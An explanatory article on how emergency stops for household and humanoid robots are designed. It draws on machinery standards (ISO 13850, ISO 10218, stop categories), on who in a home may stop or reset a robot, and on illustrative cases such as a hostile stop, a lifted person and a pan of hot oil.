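# Who should be able to stop a robot, and how emergency stops are designed

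## What an emergency stop is and who shares a home with a robot

An emergency stop, or e-stop, is a control that lets a person halt a dangerous machine with one action. On a factory robot it is usually a large red button. Engineers design it according to *Safety of machinery* (2015), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) generally known as ISO 13850. ISO defines an emergency as a hazardous situation that urgently needs to be ended or averted. The hazard may come from people's behavior as well as from a fault in the machine.

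The people near a factory robot are mostly trained employees who want roughly the same thing from its emergency stop. A home may have children, visitors, and sometimes a person who is hurting another. This difference has started to matter because companies now take orders for general-purpose household robots. In October 2025, 1X announced a humanoid called NEO, priced at $20,000 for early buyers, and promised the first deliveries to homes in 2026 (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). Tesla is further behind. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Elon Musk now aims to deliver the company's Optimus humanoid to customers in late 2027, and blames the hands, the durability and the AI for the wait.

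### What makes an AI embodied

Many robots contain no AI. Some repeat a fixed program, and others move only when a person steers them. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, uses that term only for agents whose learned intelligence works in a closed loop with their surroundings. Such an agent senses, decides, acts, and then senses what its action changed.

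A robot senses through cameras, microphones and force sensors. A learned controller, which is software whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by a programmer, selects the robot's actions. In many new robots, this controller is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and words and produces movement commands much as a chatbot produces text. Motors carry out the commands.

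A robot's mistake can injure someone directly because its motors turn the mistake into movement, while a chatbot's bad answer does no physical harm until somebody acts on it. Feng and colleagues point out that physical forces can enlarge an error before anything corrects it. *Embodied AI*, a policy paper by Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), lists hitting, cutting and maiming among the things these systems can do to people, and notes that some already work in elder-care homes. NEO weighs only 66 pounds, but 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists a lifting strength of 154 pounds and a top running speed of 6.2 metres a second. 1X has padded the body, which should make a collision milder, and covered the joints so that fingers cannot get caught. Neither measure helps when a robot is standing in a doorway and does not move.

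A learned controller is also harder to steer than a fixed program. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models (networks trained on images and text together) of the sort that roboticists use to plan a robot's actions. The models were given 8,707 generated household scenes in which a robot could reasonably do several different things. In one scene, a woman crouches crying in a hallway with water on the floor, and the robot can mop or comfort her. When the researchers told a model to prioritize a value that conflicted with its usual preference, it picked the wrong action 80% of the time on average. The tests didn't include an order to stop, so they don't show that a robot would ignore one, but they are a reason to be wary of any stop that reaches the motors only after a model has interpreted it.

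### Five kinds of stopping

People use the word "stop" for at least five different things, and Hello Robot's Stretch 4 can illustrate them all. Stretch 4 is a wheeled research robot with a tall mast and a telescoping arm that moves up and down on a lift. It can do household work, but the *Stretch 4 Safety Guide* warns that it lacks the certifications for use in consumers' homes. It is still a good example, partly because the company is so open about what the robot's stop button cannot do.

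The mildest kind of emergency stop is a command to pause. Someone says "stop" or taps a button in an app, and the software halts the movement. This works only if the software is working, as well as any microphone or network that carries the command. Stretch robots can be paused remotely. When olaghattas, a user of the company's forum, asked how to stop the robot from somewhere else, the reply pointed to a software service that turns the pause on and off. A person who can pause the robot from another building can therefore also set it moving again, which deserves as much attention as the pause itself.

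In a protective stop, the machine stops itself, without a human command, when a sensor or a safety limit trips. Stretch's lift is its strongest joint and can in theory push with more than 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20-kilogram load. The robot estimates contact force from the current in its motors, and when the force on the lift passes a threshold, the lift goes into a safety mode. The OPC Foundation, an industrial data-standards body, uses a definition from ISO's robot standard in which a protective stop keeps the program's place so that the robot can easily restart. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms for factories, calls this function a "safeguard stop" and explains that the arm keeps its motor power afterward and may resume automatically. Automatic restart is convenient when a worker has stepped through a light beam and out again, but it could be dangerous if someone's hand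 were still under Stretch's lift.

A person triggers an emergency stop, and it latches, meaning it stays engaged until someone deliberately releases it. ISO also requires it to override everything else the machine is doing. Hello Robot's Stretch has an illuminated button on its head, called the runstop. One tap halts the main joints until somebody holds the button down for more than two seconds. Hello Robot cautions that the runstop is "not equivalent to an Emergency Stop found on industrial equipment" and does not guarantee that it will make anyone safe. The two kinds of button may feel the same to press, and a frightened person will not know which one they have hit, but they differ in their engineering and in the proof that they work. TÜV Rheinland, an outside body, certified Universal Robots' emergency stop to a set level of reliability, while Stretch's runstop has no such assurance.

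People can use a stop more freely when it is gentle on the robot. The wiki of ROS, a widely used collection of robot software, describes the run stop on an older research robot, the PR2, as a "pause button" from which the robot recovers so easily that nobody should hesitate to press it. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures*, however, reserve the emergency button in the RBQ's app for critical situations, because it cuts power to all of the four-legged robot's motors. The legs do not lock, so the robot may slide or fall on a slope or a staircase.

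Switching a robot off is the routine way to end a session. Stretch has one On/Off switch that powers down the whole robot, and Hello Robot's *Quick Start Guide* recommends shutting down the onboard computer first. A robot that has stopped but still has power may move again on a single command. Cutting the power is not always safe, however. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that two-legged robots cannot simply lose power in an emergency because they have to keep their balance until they reach a stable posture. A stop should bring a robot to what engineers call a safe state. The OPC Foundation defines this as a state free of hazards, but a robot holding a person in its arms may have no such state available, so a more useful definition is the condition that poses the least danger to the people nearby.

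Lockout, the last of the five, keeps a machine off. In the United States, the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, sets the rules for it in *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*. Before reaching into a machine to repair it, a worker puts a lock on a device that physically blocks the energy, such as a circuit breaker, and the machine cannot run until the lock comes off. OSHA expressly rules out push buttons as a means of blocking energy, so neither the runstop nor any emergency stop button qualifies. If the equipment has a cord, a worker may unplug it instead, provided that the plug stays under that worker's exclusive control. Unplugging does not cut power to a robot that carries its own battery, so the nearest thing to a lockout on Stretch would be to take the battery out and lock it in a drawer.

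### The people around a household robot

Robot makers tend to write for one person, the buyer. Even in the scenes that Han and colleagues built in order to study conflicts at home, about three images in five show a single person. The number of people who may need or want to stop a household robot is larger:

- The owner, who usually controls the account. NEO's owner can schedule its chores, pilot it from anywhere in the world with a phone and a VR headset, and, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*, an article about the robot, set the hours in which the company's staff may take control of it.
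- Other adults who live there, such as a partner, a grandparent or a lodger. They may have no account, and they may never have agreed to the robot.
- A child, who may live in the home or only be visiting.
- A person receiving care, who may depend on the robot to stand up or to reach the toilet, and who may be the one it touches most.
- A paid carer, who works in someone else's home and may spend more hours beside the robot than its owner does.
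- A guest. The Robot Report lists opening the door to guests among the things NEO should do from its first day, so a visitor could meet the robot before meeting any of the residents.
- A remote operator. When NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide it from elsewhere. This person may be the first to notice that something is wrong, but sees the room only through the robot's sensors.
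- The manufacturer, which sends out the software updates and could in principle build in a way to halt every robot of a model at once.
- Police or a fire crew, who arrive in a hurry and have probably never seen the model before.

Any of them may also be the person at risk, meaning whoever may be injured by the robot or by another person. Most of the controls that 1X describes belong to the owner, but buying a robot doesn't make someone more likely to be the person trapped under it.

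### Four cases

The situations below are invented. Each puts a different strain on the factory rule that anyone may press the button.

In Case A, a robot is putting dishes away when its arm pins a resident's forearm against the kitchen counter. The resident cannot reach the emergency stop. The only person in the house who is free to help is a visiting seven-year-old, who can reach it. Nobody has shown the child how the robot works or what its arm will do once the robot stops.

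In Case B, one partner attacks the other. The robot starts to call for help, and the attacker stops the robot before the call goes through. This is a hostile stop, meaning a stop that someone makes to begin or continue harming another person.

In Case C, one partner uses the robot to frighten or confine the other. It follows them from room to room, or stands in the bedroom doorway while its owner watches and steers from work. The partner at home needs to be able to stop the robot and prevent the owner from restarting it by phone.

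In Case D, a person with dementia is walking to the bathroom at night while a robot steadies them. They no longer recognise the robot holding their arm, and they press its emergency stop. The robot can either let go, in which case they may fall, or keep gripping someone who has just told it to stop.

Cases B and C are especially hard to tell apart. In both, one adult presses the robot's stop during a conflict with a partner, and the press alone doesn't show which of the two is in danger.

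### Four questions to ask of any stop

The first question is placement, meaning where the control is and whether the person at risk can reach it. Stretch's button is on its head. AgiBot, another robot maker, tells users to learn the position of the emergency stop on the robot's remote control. Whoever holds the remote can reach that button easily, but the child in case A can't if the owner took the remote out. Placement also covers what a given button halts, which engineers call its span of control. In case B, the span of control determines whether a button that freezes the arms also cuts off the call.

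Stop authority is a person's recognised power to halt the robot. It is separate from the power to restart the robot or tell it what to do, so a guest might reasonably be allowed only to stop it. Home products that tie every control to an owner's account risk bundling the three powers together.

Reset is the deliberate release of a stop. Under the factory rules, a reset permits a restart but doesn't cause one, so a separate action has to set the machine moving. In a home, it matters who may reset the robot and from where. On Stretch, anyone who holds the runstop for two seconds can re-enable motion, and so can someone elsewhere with access to the software. For the partner in case C, a remote reset could undo the stop within moments.

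A tamper-resistant stop is hard to disable or abuse. Someone can tape over a button, hide a remote or change the code. Hello Robot designed Stretch to be open to modification, and warns that users who alter it can raise its speed and force to unsafe levels. The person who makes such a change in a laboratory is usually a researcher who knows the risk, but in a home it could be the person someone else most needs to stop.

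## Emergency stops in machinery standards: placement, authority and reset

Engineers who build factory machines can find answers to most of these questions in ISO 13850, an eleven-page standard. It applies to nearly every kind of machine, from bench drills to robot arms, although a standard for a specific kind of machine takes precedence where the two differ. It also carries some legal weight in Europe, where EU law requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop. If a manufacturer follows the officially listed standards, examiners may assume that the machine meets the law's safety requirements, as IFA, a German institute for workplace safety, explains in *Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019).

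### What one press has to do

Under clause 4.1.1.1, a single human action, such as pressing a button, must be enough to trigger the emergency stop. A phone app does not meet this requirement if the user has to unlock the phone, open the app and find the right icon.

Clause 4.1.1.2 requires the stop to be available at all times and to override every other function in every operating mode. ISO makes an exception for other protective functions, such as the release of trapped people and fire suppression. For example, the emergency stop must not disable a mechanism that opens a machine's jaws when they close on someone's hand. An earlier edition (ISO, 1996) already protected "any facilities designed to release trapped persons".

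Under clause 4.1.1.4, an emergency stop must not weaken any other safety function, so some equipment may have to stay on during a stop. For example, a magnetic chuck holds a workpiece with a magnet, and the piece could fly off if the stop cut the chuck's power.

Under clause 4.1.1.5, an emergency stop must end the dangerous movement without creating new hazards or requiring further action from anyone. The designer chooses how sharply the machine slows, the order in which its parts shut down, and the stop category, which defines how the stop handles power. The stop may also trigger another action, such as reversing a movement, but the ISO standard doesn't cover the design of reversals.

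In case A, where a robot arm pins a resident's forearm to the counter, freezing the arm would leave the forearm pinned. Under these clauses, a designer could make the arm back off after someone presses the emergency stop, but could not let the stop disable any release mechanism the arm already had. In case B, the robot's call for help resembles fire suppression in that it protects somebody and can safely continue while the arms are still. ISO had machine hazards in mind, so it would be a stretch to read the exception as requiring the robot to keep calling. But an engineer who kept the call going through a stop would not be breaking with factory practice.

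### Pressing without weighing the consequences

Clause 4.1.1.6 requires designers to build the emergency stop so that a decision to press it "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects".

A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve disappear into a machine has no time to work out whether a sudden stop might ruin the batch or drop a load. Her colleague could lose a hand if she hesitates, while an unnecessary stop usually interrupts production for only a few minutes. The European Commission notes in *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015), its guidance on this part of EU machinery law, that a split-second reaction may be crucial.

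Stopping a machine still has consequences, but the designer has to deal with them in advance. If stopping a crane abruptly would swing its load into someone, the designer has to find a gentler way to stop it before anyone uses the crane. If pressing the button still hurts someone, the design is at fault, because the person who pressed it used it as intended.

Clause 4.3.2 of ISO 13850, as quoted in the switch maker IDEC's guide to the standard, *ISO13850*, requires emergency stop devices to be directly accessible to "the operator and others who could need to actuate them". Together with clause 4.1.1.6, this suggests that anyone within reach may press the button, including a cleaner who has never seen the machine run. It would make little sense to require training for a decision that should need no thought. This is an inference, though, and both clauses bind designers rather than employers.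 A foreman who shouts at people for stopping the line can deter them from using the button without violating either clause.

By the same logic, the seven-year-old in case A should press the button, even though nobody has explained what the arm will do next. But somebody must have made pressing it safe beforehand. A factory designer knows roughly what the machine will be holding and who will be standing near it. A household robot might be holding a plate, carrying a pan of hot oil or keeping a person upright, so its designer would find it much harder to promise that stopping will always be right.

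### Where the buttons go and what they halt

ISO requires a stop device at every operator control station, unless a risk assessment shows that one is unnecessary, and anywhere else the assessment shows that one is needed. Its examples of other places include entrances, exits and loading zones. A hand-operated device should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor, which suits a standing adult. Someone lying on the floor under a machine may not be able to reach even the lowest button, which is one reason it matters that bystanders can press the button too.

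The button is red, on a yellow background where practicable, and ISO advises against putting any words or symbols on it. IDEC explains that machine operators speak different languages and may hesitate at a label they can't read. Even those who can read it are likely to react faster to the colours. Any arrows showing which way to twist the button to release it should nearly match the button's colour, because some workers would otherwise take them as directions for pressing it.

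ISO also allows pull wires, bars, handles and foot pedals. In *Collaborative Cyborg Backpack Platform (CoBorg) Standards Presentation*, D'Ascoli, Lord-Fonda and colleagues describe replacing the awkward push button on their backpack-mounted robot with a red pull cord made for treadmills.

Electrical stop buttons have their own standard, IEC 60947-5-5, which covers devices with a mechanical latch. The European Commission adds that their switches should have "direct opening action", meaning that pressing the button forces the contacts apart through rigid parts, even if they have stuck together. The latch then holds the button in, and none of this depends on software. The control circuit behind the button must reach at least performance level c on ISO's scale from a to e, which means fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours.

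The Commission also rejects some devices that people use as emergency stops. One is the flap stop, a hinged yellow flap with a red button that presses an ordinary stop switch underneath. The Commission rejects it because the button isn't available if someone leaves the flap open. Light curtains, pressure mats and laser scanners don't count either, because they are protective devices, and a machine that has them still needs an emergency stop.

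By default, each stop device must halt the whole machine. ISO permits a narrower span of control where halting all the linked machinery would create new hazards or "unnecessarily affect production". A designer may therefore consider lost production when deciding what a button halts, but a worker should never have to consider it before pressing the button.

If the designer divides a machine into several spans, people must be able to tell what each button stops from its position or from a pictogram beside it. They shouldn't need to read instructions or already know the machine. Pressing a button in one span must not create a hazard in any other span or block the emergency stop there. When setting the boundaries, the designer has to consider how much of the machine is visible and whether people could recognise a danger by its noise or smell.

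### Releasing the stop

While the stop is latched, no start command may have any effect on the stopped parts. Someone has to reset the stop by hand at the device itself, usually by twisting or pulling the button. On a wired machine, that person therefore has to stand where the person who pressed it stood. Restarting the machine takes a separate command.

Clause 4.1.4 requires manufacturers to state in the instructions that, after someone presses the button, users must inspect the machine for the reason before releasing it. But this is only an instruction, and a person can still release the button without inspecting the machine.

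ISO is much less strict about who may reset an emergency stop than about how they do it. According to IDEC, the standard requires an intentional reset but does not require any means of preventing an unintended one. Some factories used to rely on buttons that only a key could release. ISO now advises against these because someone may leave the key in the button, and the next person to hit it in an emergency could injure their hand. IDEC recommends buttons that each worker can padlock after pressing, which it sells. ISO also notes that an emergency stop does not count as protection against an unexpected start. Lockout is meant to provide that protection.

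These rules would only partly help the partner in case C. If the robot had such a button on its body, the owner could not restart it by phone from work, because someone would have to release the button by hand. But the owner could still do that after coming home.

### Portable and wireless stops

A robot programmer often stands beside the arm with a teach pendant, a handheld control for moving the robot and storing its positions, so the pendant needs its own stop button. When the pendant is unplugged, that button does nothing but still looks like a working one. ISO mentioned this confusion in a note in 1996 and had added requirements to address it by 2015. At least one stop device must always be available on the machine itself. The manufacturer must also help people tell working buttons from disconnected ones by lighting the working ones, covering the disconnected ones, or providing proper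 storage for unused pendants.

Hoist Magazine describes the same problem with wireless controllers. An untrained person who finds one lying by a machine can't tell whether it is active or which machine it controls, and may waste time pressing its buttons. According to the magazine, the standards committees reasoned that the stop button on such a controller doesn't need emergency stop markings because the trained operator knows what to press. IFA similarly treats the stop on a handheld control as a supplement to the fixed ones, intended mainly for the operator. So the idea that anyone may press an emergency stop applies most fully to the buttons on the machine. If a household robot's only emergency stop were on its remote, nobody but the person holding the remote would have one.

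Lighting up the live buttons creates its own risk because the light can fail. Someone may press a dead button that is still lit and get no response, or may not press a working button because its light has gone out. European guidance classes an unlit working button as a minor hazard, and IFA accepts this for handheld controls. For fixed buttons, IFA wants manufacturers to monitor for both faults as strictly as they protect the stop itself. If the monitoring detects a fault in the light, the machine must make an emergency stop.

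Wireless controls also make it easier to reset a machine without looking at it, since a person can release the pendant's button from behind a wall. Clause 4.6.2, which D'Ascoli and colleagues quote, therefore requires one or more additional reset devices fixed on or around the machine, unless the button's whole span of control can be observed. This is so that someone goes there and checks that the reason for the stop has gone. A power failure must not cancel a stop either. If the pendant's battery dies and someone replaces it, the machine has to remain stopped.

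According to FME (2024), a Dutch association of technology companies, a wireless control must not deactivate any other emergency stop and must clearly show whether it is connected. FME allows only one wireless device to control a machine at a time, so one person commands the machine, but anyone near a stop button can halt it. Home robots could easily work the same way, even if the owner wants sole control of the chores.

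### What an emergency stop cannot replace

ISO calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers from using it as a substitute for guards or other safety functions. An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger, reaches a button and presses it before the injury, whereas a fence keeps people away from the arm even when nobody is paying attention. Home robots have no fence, so their makers can't rely on an emergency stop to make up for an arm that moves too fast or presses too hard.

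ISO 13850 does not require an emergency stop on hand-held or hand-operated machines, or on machines where it would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would halt them no sooner than the ordinary stop control.

### What the 2025 robot standard adds

Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), better known as ISO 10218. It refers designers to ISO 13850 for emergency stops and adds some rules, which Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, summarises in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. An emergency stop is mandatory, with performance level c as the default. The default for a protective stop is one level higher, at d. This difference fits the emergency stop's role as a backup, since people who work near a robot rely on the protective stop every day.

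The 2025 edition also introduces a "normal stop", for uses such as ending a shift. It has to be safe, so the robot must not drop what it is holding. According to Umbreit, the committee also wanted to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Because anyone may press the emergency stop without hesitation, workers can be tempted to use it to switch the robot off for the night, and those who see it pressed every evening may stop treating it as a sign of danger.

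In KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, Otto Görnemann, a machine safety expert at the sensor maker SICK, described the standard's final drafts. Any portable control that can make the robot move must have an emergency stop that meets ISO 13850, and Görnemann expressly includes smartphones and tablets. The control must also have a three-position enabling button. The robot can move only while the user holds the button halfway in, and it stops if the user lets go or squeezes hard, since a frightened person might do either. Devices that only monitor the robot are exempt. Under such a rule, the phone an owner uses to steer NEO would need a physical stop button attached.

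However, ISO 10218 doesn't apply to NEO at home. It excludes consumer products, healthcare, and the lifting or transporting of people. It is written for workplaces that keep the public out and admit only "working adults", in ISO's words. Its rules are still a useful comparison because they show what engineers thought necessary even among trained staff.

The European Commission listed the new edition as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, which gives it the same legal weight as ISO 13850. ISO, which reviews its standards every five years, confirmed ISO 13850 unchanged in December 2020 and opened the next review in October 2025. It has since circulated a summary of that review, and the British standards body BSI lists the standard as current and under review. ISO is also redrafting ISO 12100, the general standard from which ISO 13850 takes its definition of an emergency stop. IBF Solutions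 reports that a third draft went out for comment in August 2026. A new edition of ISO 13850 would not automatically change the rules for industrial robots, because ISO 10218 cites the 2015 edition by date.

### A robot cell with two entrances and one pendant

In a hypothetical fenced cell, a robot arm lifts metal castings off a conveyor and places them in a press. The east door is next to the main control panel, but the press blocks the view from the panel to the west door. Opening either door while the robot is running automatically triggers a protective stop. A programmer can work inside the cell with a wireless pendant, which limits the arm to 250 millimetres a second.

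The designer installs five emergency stops: one on the control panel, one outside the west door, one just inside each door, and one on the pendant. All five halt the arm, the conveyor and the press, since any of these machines could injure someone. The gripper stays closed so that it doesn't drop a casting. The pendant goes into a cabinet when nobody is using it. The designer also puts a fixed reset button outside each door, because no single spot gives a view of the whole cell.

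One afternoon the programmer is working in the western half of the cell. She tells the arm to move left, and it comes towards her, because the robot's left is not her left. OSHA describes this as a common misunderstanding. She hits the stop on the pendant. At the same moment a passing forklift driver, who knows nothing about the robot, hits the one outside the west door. Getting the cell running again takes six steps:

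1. Both buttons stay latched. Start commands from the panel or the pendant have no effect.
2. The programmer and a colleague look for the cause, correct the program, and check that nobody is hurt or caught.
3. Everyone leaves the cell and closes both doors.
4. The colleague releases the button outside the west door. The stop continues, because the pendant's button is still latched.
5. The programmer, now at the east door, releases the pendant's button. She can't see the western half from there, so this isn't enough. She looks in and presses the fixed reset at her door, and her colleague does the same at the other. The reset is now complete, and nothing moves.
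6. The programmer presses start on the control panel, and the robot begins to work.

The forklift driver needed no permission to press the button and has no part in the restart. The weak point is the third step. Suppose a mechanic slipped in by the west door during the stop and is kneeling behind the press, where neither of the others notices him. The robot would start with him inside even if every button worked as designed. OSHA lists a similar accident in which a worker accidentally tripped a power switch while someone else was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm struck that person's hand. OSHA names a missing or badly applied lockout among the possible causes.

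## What a stop does to a robot that balances, carries or holds a person

ISO 13850 leaves the choice of stop category to the designer. On a two-legged robot, that choice can determine whether the machine sits down or falls on someone. The categories come from IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The definitions below follow wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's summary:

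- Category 0 cuts power to the motors at once, so the machine comes to rest without control.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the choice depends on a risk assessment of the machine, according to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL. Category 2 is for changing operating modes, and wenglor rules it out for stopping in danger. It leaves the motors powered, so anyone reaching in to free a trapped hand would be relying on the software that may have trapped it.

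According to the *Product manual* for ABB's IRC5 factory robot controller, the motors brake the arm for about a second in a category 1 stop before the controller cuts their power. In a category 0 stop, the controller cuts the power immediately.

The effects depend heavily on the kind of robot:

| Robot | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled, with a wide base | Coasts or brakes abruptly, but stays upright | Slows smoothly, then parks | Stands still, ready to drive |
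| Arm bolted to the floor | Brakes clamp the joints wherever they are | Motors slow the arm, then brakes hold it | Motors hold the arm in place |
| Two-legged | Falls, unless it is already sitting or something supports it | Can sit or kneel before the power goes | Keeps balancing |

A robot that balances on two wheels belongs in the bottom row, because it also falls without power.

### Why cutting the power can make things worse

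A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly making small corrections, which stop when its motors lose power. Engineers usually consider a robot arm safe once its brakes are on and its power is off. A study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) points out that a humanoid in the same condition may still topple, and that designers must generally assume a locked pose is unstable. For example, a robot that locks its joints in mid-stride may be left standing on one foot.

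An illustrative sum gives a sense of the danger. The most energy a fall can release is the robot's mass times gravity times the height of its centre of mass. For a 30-kilogram robot, which is about NEO's weight, with its centre of mass at 0.8 metres:

30 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 235 joules

The robot's fall could release up to 235 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 2.4 metres, roughly ceiling height. The robot has only 15 joules of kinetic energy when it walks at 1 metre a second, so a stop that prevents a walking collision by causing a fall could make the injury much worse. The real figure would be lower than 235 joules, because the centre of mass never quite reaches the floor and the joints and padding absorb some of the energy. If the robot crouches to lower its centre of mass to 0.4 metres before the power is cut, the maximum drops by half.

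Nathan Bivans argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that cutting a humanoid's power may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. His company, FORT Robotics, sells safety controls for robots.

But a controlled halt takes time and space. Suppose, again for illustration, that a robot is moving at 1 metre a second, takes half a second to react to the button, and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It travels:

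(1 × 0.5) + 1² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 metres

The robot covers two-thirds of that distance before it begins to slow, so a quicker reaction would help more than harder braking. Lowering the speed would help even more, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 2 metres a second, the total stopping distance is 2 metres. At NEO's listed top running speed of 6.2 metres a second, it would be almost 13 metres, which is longer than most rooms.

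Rainbow Robotics tells users of its four-legged RBQ to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 metre on flat ground, and possibly more on slopes or uneven floors. In a small kitchen, the person who pressed the button could be that close to the robot.

### Damped joints and controlled crouches

The RBQ has a push button on its rear that puts all its joints into a state called High Damping. The joints resist outside forces but no longer accept commands, and the robot may settle to the floor. This is gentler than the emergency button in the RBQ's app, which cuts the power. A stranger would have no reason to expect the two emergency controls to do different things.

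Damping could also help someone the robot has pinned, because a damped joint should give way to a slow, steady push, while a braked one would not move. But the robot's weight may press down on the person as it settles.

Under Rainbow's recovery instructions, users start by releasing the button and returning the robot to its standing posture. Finding the cause is the last step, required before the robot goes back to work. ISO says users should look for the cause before they release the button. The order matters if someone is underneath the robot when it stands up.

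Agility Robotics had to redesign the stop on Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot, after putting robots to work. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, one version relied on a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit would fall if communication failed. The company then put a safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop, so that Digit could halt under control before losing power, even if the connection dropped. Agility still did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and has kept its deployed Digits behind physical barriers.

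In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work without those barriers. According to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026), the robot watches for people and avoids them, stops or sits down. In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. This is a protective stop, since nobody presses anything, but kneeling would also be a good way to finish an emergency stop because the robot would have much less far to fall. However, kneeling takes a moment and requires a clear patch of floor, so it could be dangerous on a staircase or beside a crawling baby.

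A robot can cut power to some of its motors while others keep running. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive describes a humanoid that powers off parts of itself when it recognises a person. An emergency stop could work in a similar way, cutting power to an empty arm at once and to the legs only after they have lowered the robot.

### Hot oil, a lifted person and a trapped hand

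An arm that is carrying something shouldn't go limp when it is stopped. If someone presses the stop while a robot is carrying a pan of hot oil, the safe state is for the pan to be level and still, preferably on a heatproof surface. The gripper should keep holding the pan after the stop, so it must stay closed without power, perhaps with a spring. According to an ISO technical report on grippers, which IEEE quotes, loss of power should not "lead to loss of load".

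The robot must also brake gently. Braking at 2 metres per second squared would tilt the surface of the oil by about 12 degrees. In a 28-centimetre pan, the oil would climb nearly 3 centimetres up the front wall, and sloshing could take it higher. Halving the deceleration would halve the climb, but the robot in the earlier calculation would then need a metre to stop. A two-legged robot must also get down without tipping the pan, so it should first set the pan on a counter if it can reach one.

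When a robot is lifting a person, the safe state is to have the person's weight on a bed, a chair or the floor. The stop should hold them and then lower them slowly, because letting go could drop them and freezing would leave them hanging in the robot's arms. A robot with legs would also have to keep its balance under the extra weight. A slow descent can still be a category 1 stop if the power goes off at the end, though it might take ten seconds, compared with one second for ABB's arm. The descent should pause if the person meets an obstacle, such as a wheelchair armrest. If the motors fail, brakes should hold the arms, and a carer should be able to lower the person by hand, as with many patient hoists.

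When a gripper has closed on someone's hand, the stop should loosen the grip enough for the hand to come out. This conflicts with the design for the pan, because a spring that holds the pan without power would also hold the hand. A designer can limit the spring's force and put a manual release on the outside of the gripper, where a bystander can find it. Opening the gripper would not help in case A, where the arm has to back off.

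In Case D, where a person with dementia presses the stop while a robot steadies them, the robot has an option between holding and releasing. It could stop walking and open its hand, but leave its arm in place as a rail. This would end the grip the person objected to without taking away the support, though it wouldn't catch someone who was already falling.

One button may therefore have to make a robot hold, lower or release, and a frightened person shouldn't have to choose which. If a learned controller chooses only after the button is pressed, the stop depends on software that may have caused the emergency. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, suggests a way to avoid this for industrial robots that lose their authorization partway through a task. Engineers would approve in advance how the robot should exit each action, because stopping midway can create its own risks. They would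 then interrupt the robot at random points and check whether it follows the plan.

The same method could work for an emergency stop at home. Before the robot lifted the pan, its software would register "hold level" with a separate, simpler safety controller, which would carry out that instruction if someone pressed the button. But circumstances can change afterward. If a child's fingers got between the gripper and the pan handle, "hold" would be the wrong response, and the manual release would still be necessary.

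### Standards for robots that balance

The IEEE group published its final report in September 2025. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather of ASTM International describes the report as a roadmap for future standards rather than a standard itself. The group found that most robot safety standards are written for robots with a fixed or stable base. It identified one exception, the American standard R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots, which doesn't exclude legged machines but covers only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists R15.08-1 as reaffirmed in 2026.

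IEEE suggests that a robot near a person should adopt a pose from which it would fall away from them if it lost power or someone hit the emergency stop. It also gives an example of a keep-clear zone around the robot, with a radius equal to the robot's height and shifted according to how the robot is moving. In a narrow hallway with a person on either side, there may be no safe direction for the robot to fall.

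It is also difficult to prove that a balancing robot's stop works. Engineers rate ordinary safety functions by their dangerous failures per hour, which suits a switch or a relay. But a robot can lose its balance without any part failing, for instance when someone bumps into it on a wet floor. IEEE therefore wants tests that measure how often a robot succeeds under realistic disturbances. No standard tests of this kind existed when its group reported, so each manufacturer had to prove that its own robot was safe enough.

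ISO is drafting a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Novanta, a technology company that takes part in the drafting, says the aim is to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. Its *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. In late 2026 the standard is a committee draft awaiting a wider vote and final approval, so its requirements may still change.

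Even a finished ISO 25785-1 would leave out most of the situations above. It excludes robots in homes and loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal or acid. For robots outside industry, ISO points to other standards, such as ISO 13482 on personal care robots. IEEE notes that ISO 13482 calls for designers to minimise instability but refers them to wheelchair tests, which don't cover a machine that balances itself.

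China may move faster. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards, including one on the mechanical safety of humanoids, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. The comment period runs from 3 to 9 December. The consultation is about whether to write the standards, so it doesn't yet settle what a stop must do.

Robot makers are closely involved in the ISO work. Agility proposed the new standard, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Kevin Reese of Agility, Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics and Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade group, help lead the American delegation. Rocket Drew of The Information reported that the process had exposed a rift among roboticists over how strict the rules should be.

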